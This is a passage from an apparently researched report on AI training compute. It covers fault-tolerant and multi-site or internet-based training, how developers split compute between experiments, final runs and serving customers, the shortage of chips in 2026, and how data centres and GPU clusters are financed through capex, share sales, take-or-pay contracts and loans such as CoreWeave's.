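Failures lower a run's utilisation further, beyond what is lost while chips wait. If Meta's 45 per cent of peak speed is for 16-bit numbers, restarting the whole cluster after failures lowers utilisation over the run to 20 per cent, while the new method keeps it at 36 per cent. The same run would take almost twice as long with full restarts.

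When a replica drops out, each step also covers less text, which could in principle harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues trained small models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at once. The loss fluctuated for a while but ended up where it would have been without failures.

Google has gone further by letting groups of chips train independently. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), its researchers divided a run among several groups, which they call learners. A central program on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever learners are available and never waits for all of them. The researchers simulated the share of a cluster's time that would go to useful work:

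| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure stops the whole run | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| Whole run pauses, then continues on fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 8 independent learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 independent learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Google's simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, which is more than three times the rate implied by Meta's 18-minute figure. At 150,000 chips, that means a failure every three and a half minutes. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a cluster would need about 500,000 chips to fail that often, so the table overstates the problem for clusters of 2026 size. The percentages also come from simulated chips, while the real experiments used roughly a thousand chips.

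Other methods aim to reduce the disruption from each failure. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes swapping in a replacement machine while the job keeps running, so the job doesn't have to go back to an old checkpoint. Some systems do part of the calculation twice to keep a backup always ready, but *Chameleon* notes that this nearly doubles the computing and memory a run needs, even when nothing fails.

It is hard to say which method is best. *FailBench* (2026) found no published study that compared them on the same cluster with the same failures. Its own comparison, on eight GPUs, shows which methods stop the whole job but not how much time each would save on 100,000 chips.

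### Training across several sites

Exchanging gradients between replicas tolerates delay much better than the traffic inside them, so a developer can put replicas in different places. Meta's 98,000 GPUs were in four buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

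Training across several sites offers a way around the limits on power at a single site. Epoch AI examined what it would take to train on 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the sites. Their 3.7 million GPUs could complete a run of 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation.

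Epoch AI tested the plan on a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained with batches of 1.1 billion tokens. The run would take 1.8 million steps of at most 4.8 seconds each. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the whole ring. Sending the gradients takes longer, but would take 0.22 seconds over a connection of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. In the worst case, the exchanges would lengthen the run by five days.

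The plan makes the large assumption that developers have already solved the coordination problems inside each site. Training with 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days would exceed the limit that Epoch AI estimated for moving data with present technology. More sites also mean more permits and more links that can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building single campuses where they can get the power, and to spread a run over several sites only at around 10 gigawatts.

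Much smaller projects could use the same approach. If OpenAI's next run needs slightly more power than its Texas site has, a second site connected by fibre could make up the difference. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Cisco and Marvell were developing equipment to link distant data centres, and that Google had designed a network, Virgo, to run a whole campus as one system.

### Training with less communication

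A developer without a dedicated fibre network has to reduce the amount of data its sites exchange. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and apply the result to a shared model, from which they all continue training. The original experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut data traffic by as much as 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

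The method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because copies that train separately drift apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, reaching the same quality would take six times as much compute.

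Google's newer version may have reduced this penalty. With eight learners, its models matched ordinary training at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, including when the researchers simulated frequent failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed data centres can often get without building new lines. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been over the same connections. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

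These models are still tiny by frontier standards, though Google's researchers expect the method to work better as models grow.

Google's method can also use chips that would otherwise be idle. One experiment began with four learners and added up to 12 more for half of a fixed amount of computing, as if chips became free at night. With all 12 added, the run finished in 62 per cent of the original time, almost exactly what perfect use of the extra chips would give. With conventional training, the same extra chips cut the time only to 80 per cent, and adding fewer chips made the run slower.

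Chips of different ages can work together in the same way. Google combined two generations of its TPUs, with the slowest learners 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and then added further differences in speed. The resulting model scored about as well as one trained with the learners waiting for each other, and no chip had to stand idle. A company with several generations of hardware in several regions could therefore add older chips to a large run. Other customers also want those chips while H100 rents are so high, but the network no longer prevents their use.

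### Runs over the open internet

Some small companies want to train models on computers that belong to many different owners, but ordinary internet connections make this much harder. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with conventional data parallelism would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

The recent runs over the internet therefore compress what they send or split the model differently. In the table, the compute figures for the two 2026 runs apply the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token:

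| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 6×10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8×10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6×10^22 FLOP |

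Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest of these. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Participants sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, each shortened to 2 bits, and kept a record of what they left out to add to later updates. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. A checking program tested whether each participant's contribution lowered the loss, and a cryptocurrency network paid participants for useful work.

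The groups spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, compared with 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1. But the batch sizes imply that the chips reached only about a fifth of their peak speed, so utilisation in the usual sense was low. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as much text.

Ordinary computers took part in training Pluralis-8B. *Agora* (2026), the paper about it, explains that each machine held only a few layers, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. The run took 40 days and was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional run on H100s.

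Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the same gap between training runs over the internet and the frontier. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that this growth would last and concluded that they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. There is no sign of faster growth in the two runs of 2026.

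### How far spare chips can replace one large cluster

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible and sees the number of available chips as the main obstacle. It compared two existing networks of volunteers and small operators. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, could have completed a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's, in 100 days. The computers that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would be enough for a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays the owners of its computers, and a training network would have to pay its contributors too.

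Completing a run the size of Grok 4's in the time Covenant-72B took would require about 18,000 groups of GPUs like those that trained Covenant-72B, or more than 140,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is more than the 100,000 reported in the press for GPT-6 Astra, and it doesn't account for the loss of quality from having so many separate copies of the model. Applying Epoch AI's sixfold penalty would bring the total to nearly 900,000. Few of those chips would be spare during a shortage.

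Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because each machine can generate attempts at tasks on its own, with only occasional updated copies of the model. Those copies can be two to five updates old. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines generating attempts and a central group of chips updating the model. The machines generating attempts supplied four times as much compute as the chips doing the updates.

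Spare chips are therefore most useful to a company that already owns several large sites. It can connect the sites with fibre for pre-training, use older hardware and idle chips where the connections are slower, and generate reinforcement-learning attempts almost anywhere. Universities or governments that pool smaller machines could train useful models, but to match the size of a frontier company's largest run they would still need about as many chips, and probably more.

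## How AI companies divide their compute

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. A single training run using all of it for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra in 2026 equal about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of the company's end-of-2025 total. OpenAI needs most of its chips for experiments and for inference (answering users' requests), and the size of a run is also limited because the chips are spread over many sites.

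### How much compute each developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
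| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power capacity into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025, which gives 1.64 million.

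The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips.

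Google and Meta own far more accelerators than their AI labs use. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and both companies run large recommender systems, which choose the ads and posts that people see. Outsiders can only guess how much is left for the labs, so the estimates of lab compute have the widest intervals for these two companies.

### Experiments and final runs

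AI companies use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runts took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (text generated by one model to train another), basic research and unreleased models.

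The Chinese companies published their R&D compute spending when they went public, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over four quarters. Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for one year's share of research compute that OpenAI was paying off over several years. Epoch AI assumed the payments would take two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total.

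Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs for models released about three months after the spending. For most models, they converted FLOP into dollars at rental prices, drawing the utilisation and the hourly price at random 50,000 times to see how much the estimate varied. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest run of the period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, most of the estimated $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D total.

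The exact shares are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes research on video. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its R&D total covers only fees to outside suppliers, not the hardware it owns.

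These are also shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. Engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10 per cent of the spending would account for 18 per cent of the FLOP.

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

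### Serving customers

Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. The table combines estimates by Epoch AI, which come partly from press reports, with figures that Anthropic published in its share prospectus in October 2026:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Serving share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
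| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | 5% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025. Anthropic's serving share fell from 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 27 per cent a year later, while its revenue grew 14-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic spent up to another $640 million on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026.

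The fall came partly from cheaper serving and partly from a lack of chips. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

For a company in that position, training means giving up sales. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the half-year from $2.4 billion of serving compute, or nearly $7 per dollar. At that rate, moving $100 million of chip time from customers to a training run would give up almost $700 million in sales. The real loss would be smaller because Anthropic shares revenue with the cloud companies that resell Claude, and the next customer would probably bring in less than the average one. Anthropic still put two-thirds of its compute into R&D and internal use, presumably because it expects to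 lose customers if its next model falls behind.

Internal use is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, has recently doubled about every month when valued at the prices customers pay.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

Research compute sometimes has better uses than a bigger final run. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training (all training after pre-training, now largely reinforcement learning). With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling post-training compute would add $4 million, compared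 with $400 million for pre-training. Alternatively, the developer could keep spending $2 million on the better post-training, cut pre-training to $20 million and get the same performance. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But developers have to design the training tasks and run experiments to find which tasks and settings help, and each experiment takes longer and uses more chips on a larger model. OpenAI didn't have the spare compute for this, and it was short of time because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. It did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its projected R&D compute spending still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

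The saving could not last. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training would take as much compute as tripling pre-training, so Epoch AI expected a larger run for GPT-6.

### Models too large to serve quickly

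A developer must also be able to serve the model it trains. To generate text, accelerators repeatedly read the model's parameters from high-bandwidth memory. If the model does not fit in the memory of one rack, the developer has to split it across several and process the text on each in turn, so users wait longer and each answer occupies more hardware.

One analyst has estimated the largest model that each generation of hardware can serve at up to 80 tokens a second per user. A GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If half of that holds parameters and the other half holds the text the model is working on, there is room for 20 trillion parameters at four bits each. The analyst compared these limits with the model size that would make best use of the largest run each year, assuming that a model uses only about an eighth of its parameters for any one token:

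| Year | Largest run | Best model size for that run | Largest model served at speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2×10^25 FLOP | 1.4 trillion parameters | 1.3 trillion (H100) |
| 2024 | 2×10^26 FLOP | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion (H200) |
| 2025 | 6×10^26 FLOP | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion (GB200) |
| 2026 | 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 10 trillion | 20 trillion (GB300) |
| 2027 | 6×10^27 FLOP | 30 trillion | 83 trillion (Rubin) |

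These are all one person's estimates, and the companies do not publish their model sizes. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but a lower limit, because its chips take 36 milliseconds to read all their memory, compared with 24 for the GB200's. At the target speed, there is time to pass through two GB200 racks but only one GB300 rack.

By this estimate, the memory shortage was worst in 2024, when the largest training run would have suited a model almost four times the size that could be served quickly. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, before OpenAI had enough GB200 racks to serve it. If it had about 7 trillion parameters, as the analyst suspects, it would have needed five of the older eight-chip servers and produced at most 44 tokens a second. The difficulty of serving it may have been another reason to make GPT-5 smaller, though Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs mattered to that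 decision.

Memory no longer rules out the largest runs of 2026, but the margin is small. The analyst's limits ignore network delays between chips. Storing each parameter in eight bits instead of four, which can preserve more accuracy, would cut the 2026 limit to 10 trillion parameters.

### Rationing in 2026

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

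Demand grew faster than compute spending. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue therefore grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, while their compute spending takes roughly a year to grow as much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even though hyperscalers were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures that year.

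Anthropic ran short of compute because it usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" and presented this as responsible. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and would suffer for it. The popularity of Claude Code, its programming tool, contributed to frequent outages, and in March an Anthropic founder went to xAI's offices to negotiate for chips. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above its long-term rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

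Companies that own their chips also ration them. Meta considered supplying Anthropic with compute but decided against it for now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic but also need chips for their own AI products. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

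Researchers inside Google compete for the same supply of compute. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the company paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of language models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process to move chips to projects he favours. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute. Most of this account comes from unnamed insiders, but it shows that even the company with the most AI compute in the world cannot meet every team's request for it.

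### How long the largest developers can outgrow the industry

The leading developers can still get more compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommender systems, image and video generation, and people running freely available models.

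The five developers' share of working chips depends on how quickly buyers install them. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of 16 million and 51 per cent of 12 million.

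While that headroom lasts, OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than chip production by outbidding other users. In an Epoch AI example, the two start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third a year and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five years. If the combined share of all five developers grew at that pace from 38 per cent at the end of 2025, they would need every AI chip in the world by about the spring of 2029. Growth would have to slow before then, because other users hold many of the chips under long contracts and Google and Meta would not shut down their advertising systems.

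Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers can increase their compute only as fast as the supply of chips grows. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI expects that spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

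Progress would continue past that point, since even constant spending adds chips each year and newer chips are faster. But a developer whose total compute triples each year cannot enlarge its biggest run fivefold each year for long. The run's share of total compute would have to double about every 16 months, leaving a smaller share for experiments and customers.

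## How companies pay for compute

At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, a new data centre for the 400,000 Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI's next model may need would cost about $32 billion, although the run would use up only about $1.9 billion of that value. Somebody has to find the $32 billion before training starts, and will get most of it back only if the chips stay in use for years afterwards. Companies do this in several ways:

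| Arrangement | Who pays at the start | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own profits | The hyperscaler | Its shareholders |
| Sale of shares in an AI developer | Investors | Those investors |
| Cloud company's investment in a developer | The cloud company, which gets much of the money back as rent | The cloud company, on both its shares and its rent |
| Take-or-pay contract | The cloud company, helped by the customer's deposit | The customer, unless it goes bankrupt |
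| Loan secured on chips | Mostly lenders | The borrower's shareholders, then the lenders |
| Separate project company | Lenders and a site developer | The developer, then the lenders or a guarantor |
| Chip maker's guarantee | Lenders | The chip maker, up to a limit |

### What hyperscalers can pay for themselves

Paying out of profits is simplest because a company needs no lender or customer contract. If demand for AI falls, its profits fall too, but its other businesses keep it in business. Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026) to expect the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) to spend nearly $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

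These companies are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI found that their capital expenditure was growing about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow only 23 per cent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if those trends continued. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI extrapolated that spending would overtake cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta later that year, but by October 2026 The Next Web was reporting that both companies already spent more than they took in.

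Hyperscalers have therefore turned to outside money. The Decoder reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Hyperscalers also rent buildings from other companies. A lease takes little cash at signing and stays off the balance sheet until it begins, but the hyperscaler still owes the rent if demand falls. The credit-rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the five companies, according to a February report by Fortune (2026). By late October, Bloomberg put the five companies' total commitments to future spending at more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years.

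### Anthropic's public offering

A developer without a hyperscaler's profits can sell shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment, so this funding cannot cause a default. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Before the offering its valuation was $965 billion, according to Park, a writer for the news site Forkast.

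The $81 billion from the offering would cover about two years of Anthropic's compute at the nearly $10 billion a quarter that Epoch AI estimates, or about one year if spending keeps growing fourfold annually. The offering alone therefore cannot fund years of expansion, though revenue also pays much of the bill.

### Investments that come back as rent

Cloud companies have paid for much of the computing behind the leading models by investing in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google made similar investments in Anthropic, which rents chips from both.

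If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the company's cloud, the cloud company gets shares and records $1 billion of revenue. Providing the computing costs it perhaps $500 million in electricity and wear on the chips, since rental prices are about twice the amortised cost. But it must buy the chips first, and if the developer fails, it loses both the value of its shares and a customer.

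A developer whose investor supplies its chips gets compute it could not otherwise afford, but it has to adapt its software to those chips. Anthropic spent years adapting its software and now uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. In April 2026 Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansion deals with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI now rents compute from Amazon and Google as well as Microsoft, as Epoch AI reported.

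### Take-or-pay contracts and the Colossus rental

Most rented compute comes with a take-or-pay contract, which obliges the customer to pay for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. The cloud company buys the hardware and the customer pays over several years, so the customer carries the risk of weak demand until the contract ends, unless it becomes unable to pay. Axios pointed out that developers often have to sign before they know how many customers of their own they will have.

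The shortage has let cloud companies pass more of the risk to smaller customers. They demand deposits of up to 30 per cent and sometimes also a guarantor who will pay if a startup cannot, according to the Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Some startups expected a surge in demand that never came and had to resell their capacity. Venture capital firms now offer to guarantee contracts for companies they back, or reserve clusters and rent them to those companies. Y Combinator, a programme for startups, set up a shared cluster after one of its companies could not find a suitable contract for 120 GPUs over two months.

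The largest known rental between rivals began in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, and up to $45 billion in total. Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of power and the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 56 days.

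If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, more than twice what an H100 cost on a one-year contract that spring. The deal also includes a share of Colossus 2, which lowers the true price by an unknown amount, though Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium. In return, Anthropic got chips that were already running. SpaceX had already paid for them, and during the contract it no longer depends on its own AI products to earn the money back.

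### What happens to a loan when rents fall

Neoclouds lack the profits of a hyperscaler, so they borrow most of the cost of their chips and pledge the chips as security. Suppose that a neocloud builds a $1 billion cluster with $250 million of its own money and borrows the other 75 per cent at 9 per cent over five years. Equal yearly payments follow from the standard formula:

yearly payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

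With these numbers, $750 million × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09^−5) is about $193 million a year.

Lenders compare that payment with the money the cluster earns. A contract that leaves $240 million a year after running costs gives:

debt-service cover = $240 million ÷ $193 million = 1.24

The neocloud keeps the remaining $47 million a year. The trouble starts if the contract ends before the loan does. Suppose that the customer signed for three years at $390 million a year and that running costs are $150 million, roughly the same proportion of revenue as at CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. At the end of the third year the neocloud still owes $339 million, and it must find a customer for the last two years at whatever rent the market then offers:

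| Change in rent at renewal | Yearly rent | After running costs | Cover | After loan payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% rise | $468 million | $318 million | 1.65 | +$125 million |
| No change | $390 million | $240 million | 1.24 | +$47 million |
| 10% fall | $351 million | $201 million | 1.04 | +$8 million |
| 20% fall | $312 million | $162 million | 0.84 | −$31 million |
| 40% fall | $234 million | $84 million | 0.44 | −$109 million |

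A 12 per cent fall in rent uses up the whole margin, because the running costs and loan payments stay the same. If the rent falls further, the neocloud has to make up the difference from other income or default, in which case the lenders can seize the chips. If the cluster loses 28 per cent of its value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, it is worth about $380 million after three years, only slightly more than the debt. A wave of defaults would lower the price of used chips by putting many on sale at once.

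GPU rents could fall sharply in a glut. Ken Griffin, the head of the investment firm Citadel, compared GPU rental to the airline business, where running costs are also low once the equipment has been bought. He said that "the moment you have overcapacity, pricing goes into freefall", because an owner earns more by renting chips at a low price than by switching them off. If H100 rents fell by about 70 per cent, to the cost of the same computing on newer chips, a cluster like the one above could not cover its running costs.

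### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with American regulators, describes a loan of this kind. In May 2026 one of its subsidiaries borrowed $3.1 billion, mainly to buy GPU servers for particular customer contracts. The loan runs until November 2031 at an interest rate 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing overnight. The lenders have a claim on almost everything the subsidiary owns, and CoreWeave itself guarantees the debt.

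The subsidiary must keep its cover at 1.35 or more, so the example above, at 1.24, would break the rule. To comply, it would need $260 million a year after running costs instead of $240 million, or a loan of about $690 million instead of $750 million.

CoreWeave's other borrowing in 2026 shows how much the customer contract affects the interest rate:

| Debt | What stands behind it | Interest rate |
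|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion loan, March | Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points |
| Bonds, April | CoreWeave's general ability to pay | 9.75% |
| $3.1 billion loan, May | Customer contracts that last as long as the loan | SOFR + 4.5 points |
| $2.6 billion loan, August | Customer contracts averaging about three years, with a five-year loan | SOFR + 5.5 points |

CoreWeave raised an $8.5 billion loan backed by its contracts with Meta (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal*, 2026). It got its lowest rate on this loan even though it promised the lenders the least. According to its filing, CoreWeave guaranteed the debt only against specified "bad acts", so the lenders would bear the loss if Meta stopped paying. They accepted that risk because Meta is far richer than CoreWeave.

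The August loan has the same weakness as the worked example, since its contracts end about two years before the debt does. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs. But the lenders also charged for the risk. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reported that the bankers first offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above SOFR and had to go up to 5.5. So far the lenders' bet looks good, because rents for older chips have risen.

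CoreWeave's debt nearly doubled in six months, from $25 billion at the end of March to about $47 billion at the end of September. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of $207 million and owed $846 million in interest, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Operating profit is calculated after deducting the chips' loss of value. Before that deduction, CoreWeave's adjusted profit was $2.26 billion, 2.7 times the interest, but it also has to repay the loans. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on share prices falling, estimates that CoreWeave earns only 2 to 3 per cent a year before tax on the money invested.

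CoreWeave's main defence is its $132.5 billion of committed customer contracts. It can count that money as revenue only as it delivers the capacity, and to do so it plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Customers now fund some of this spending through prepayments and deposits, which CoreWeave expected to total about $9 billion in the three months after its November results.

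### Project companies

A developer or cloud company can keep a debt separate from the rest of its business by setting up a company that owns one set of chips or one building. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of such debt funding Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion.

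The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Lenders led by Apollo, an investment firm, committed $34.5 billion to a company called AI XPV Platform, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the hardware that secures it. The loans come in three groups:

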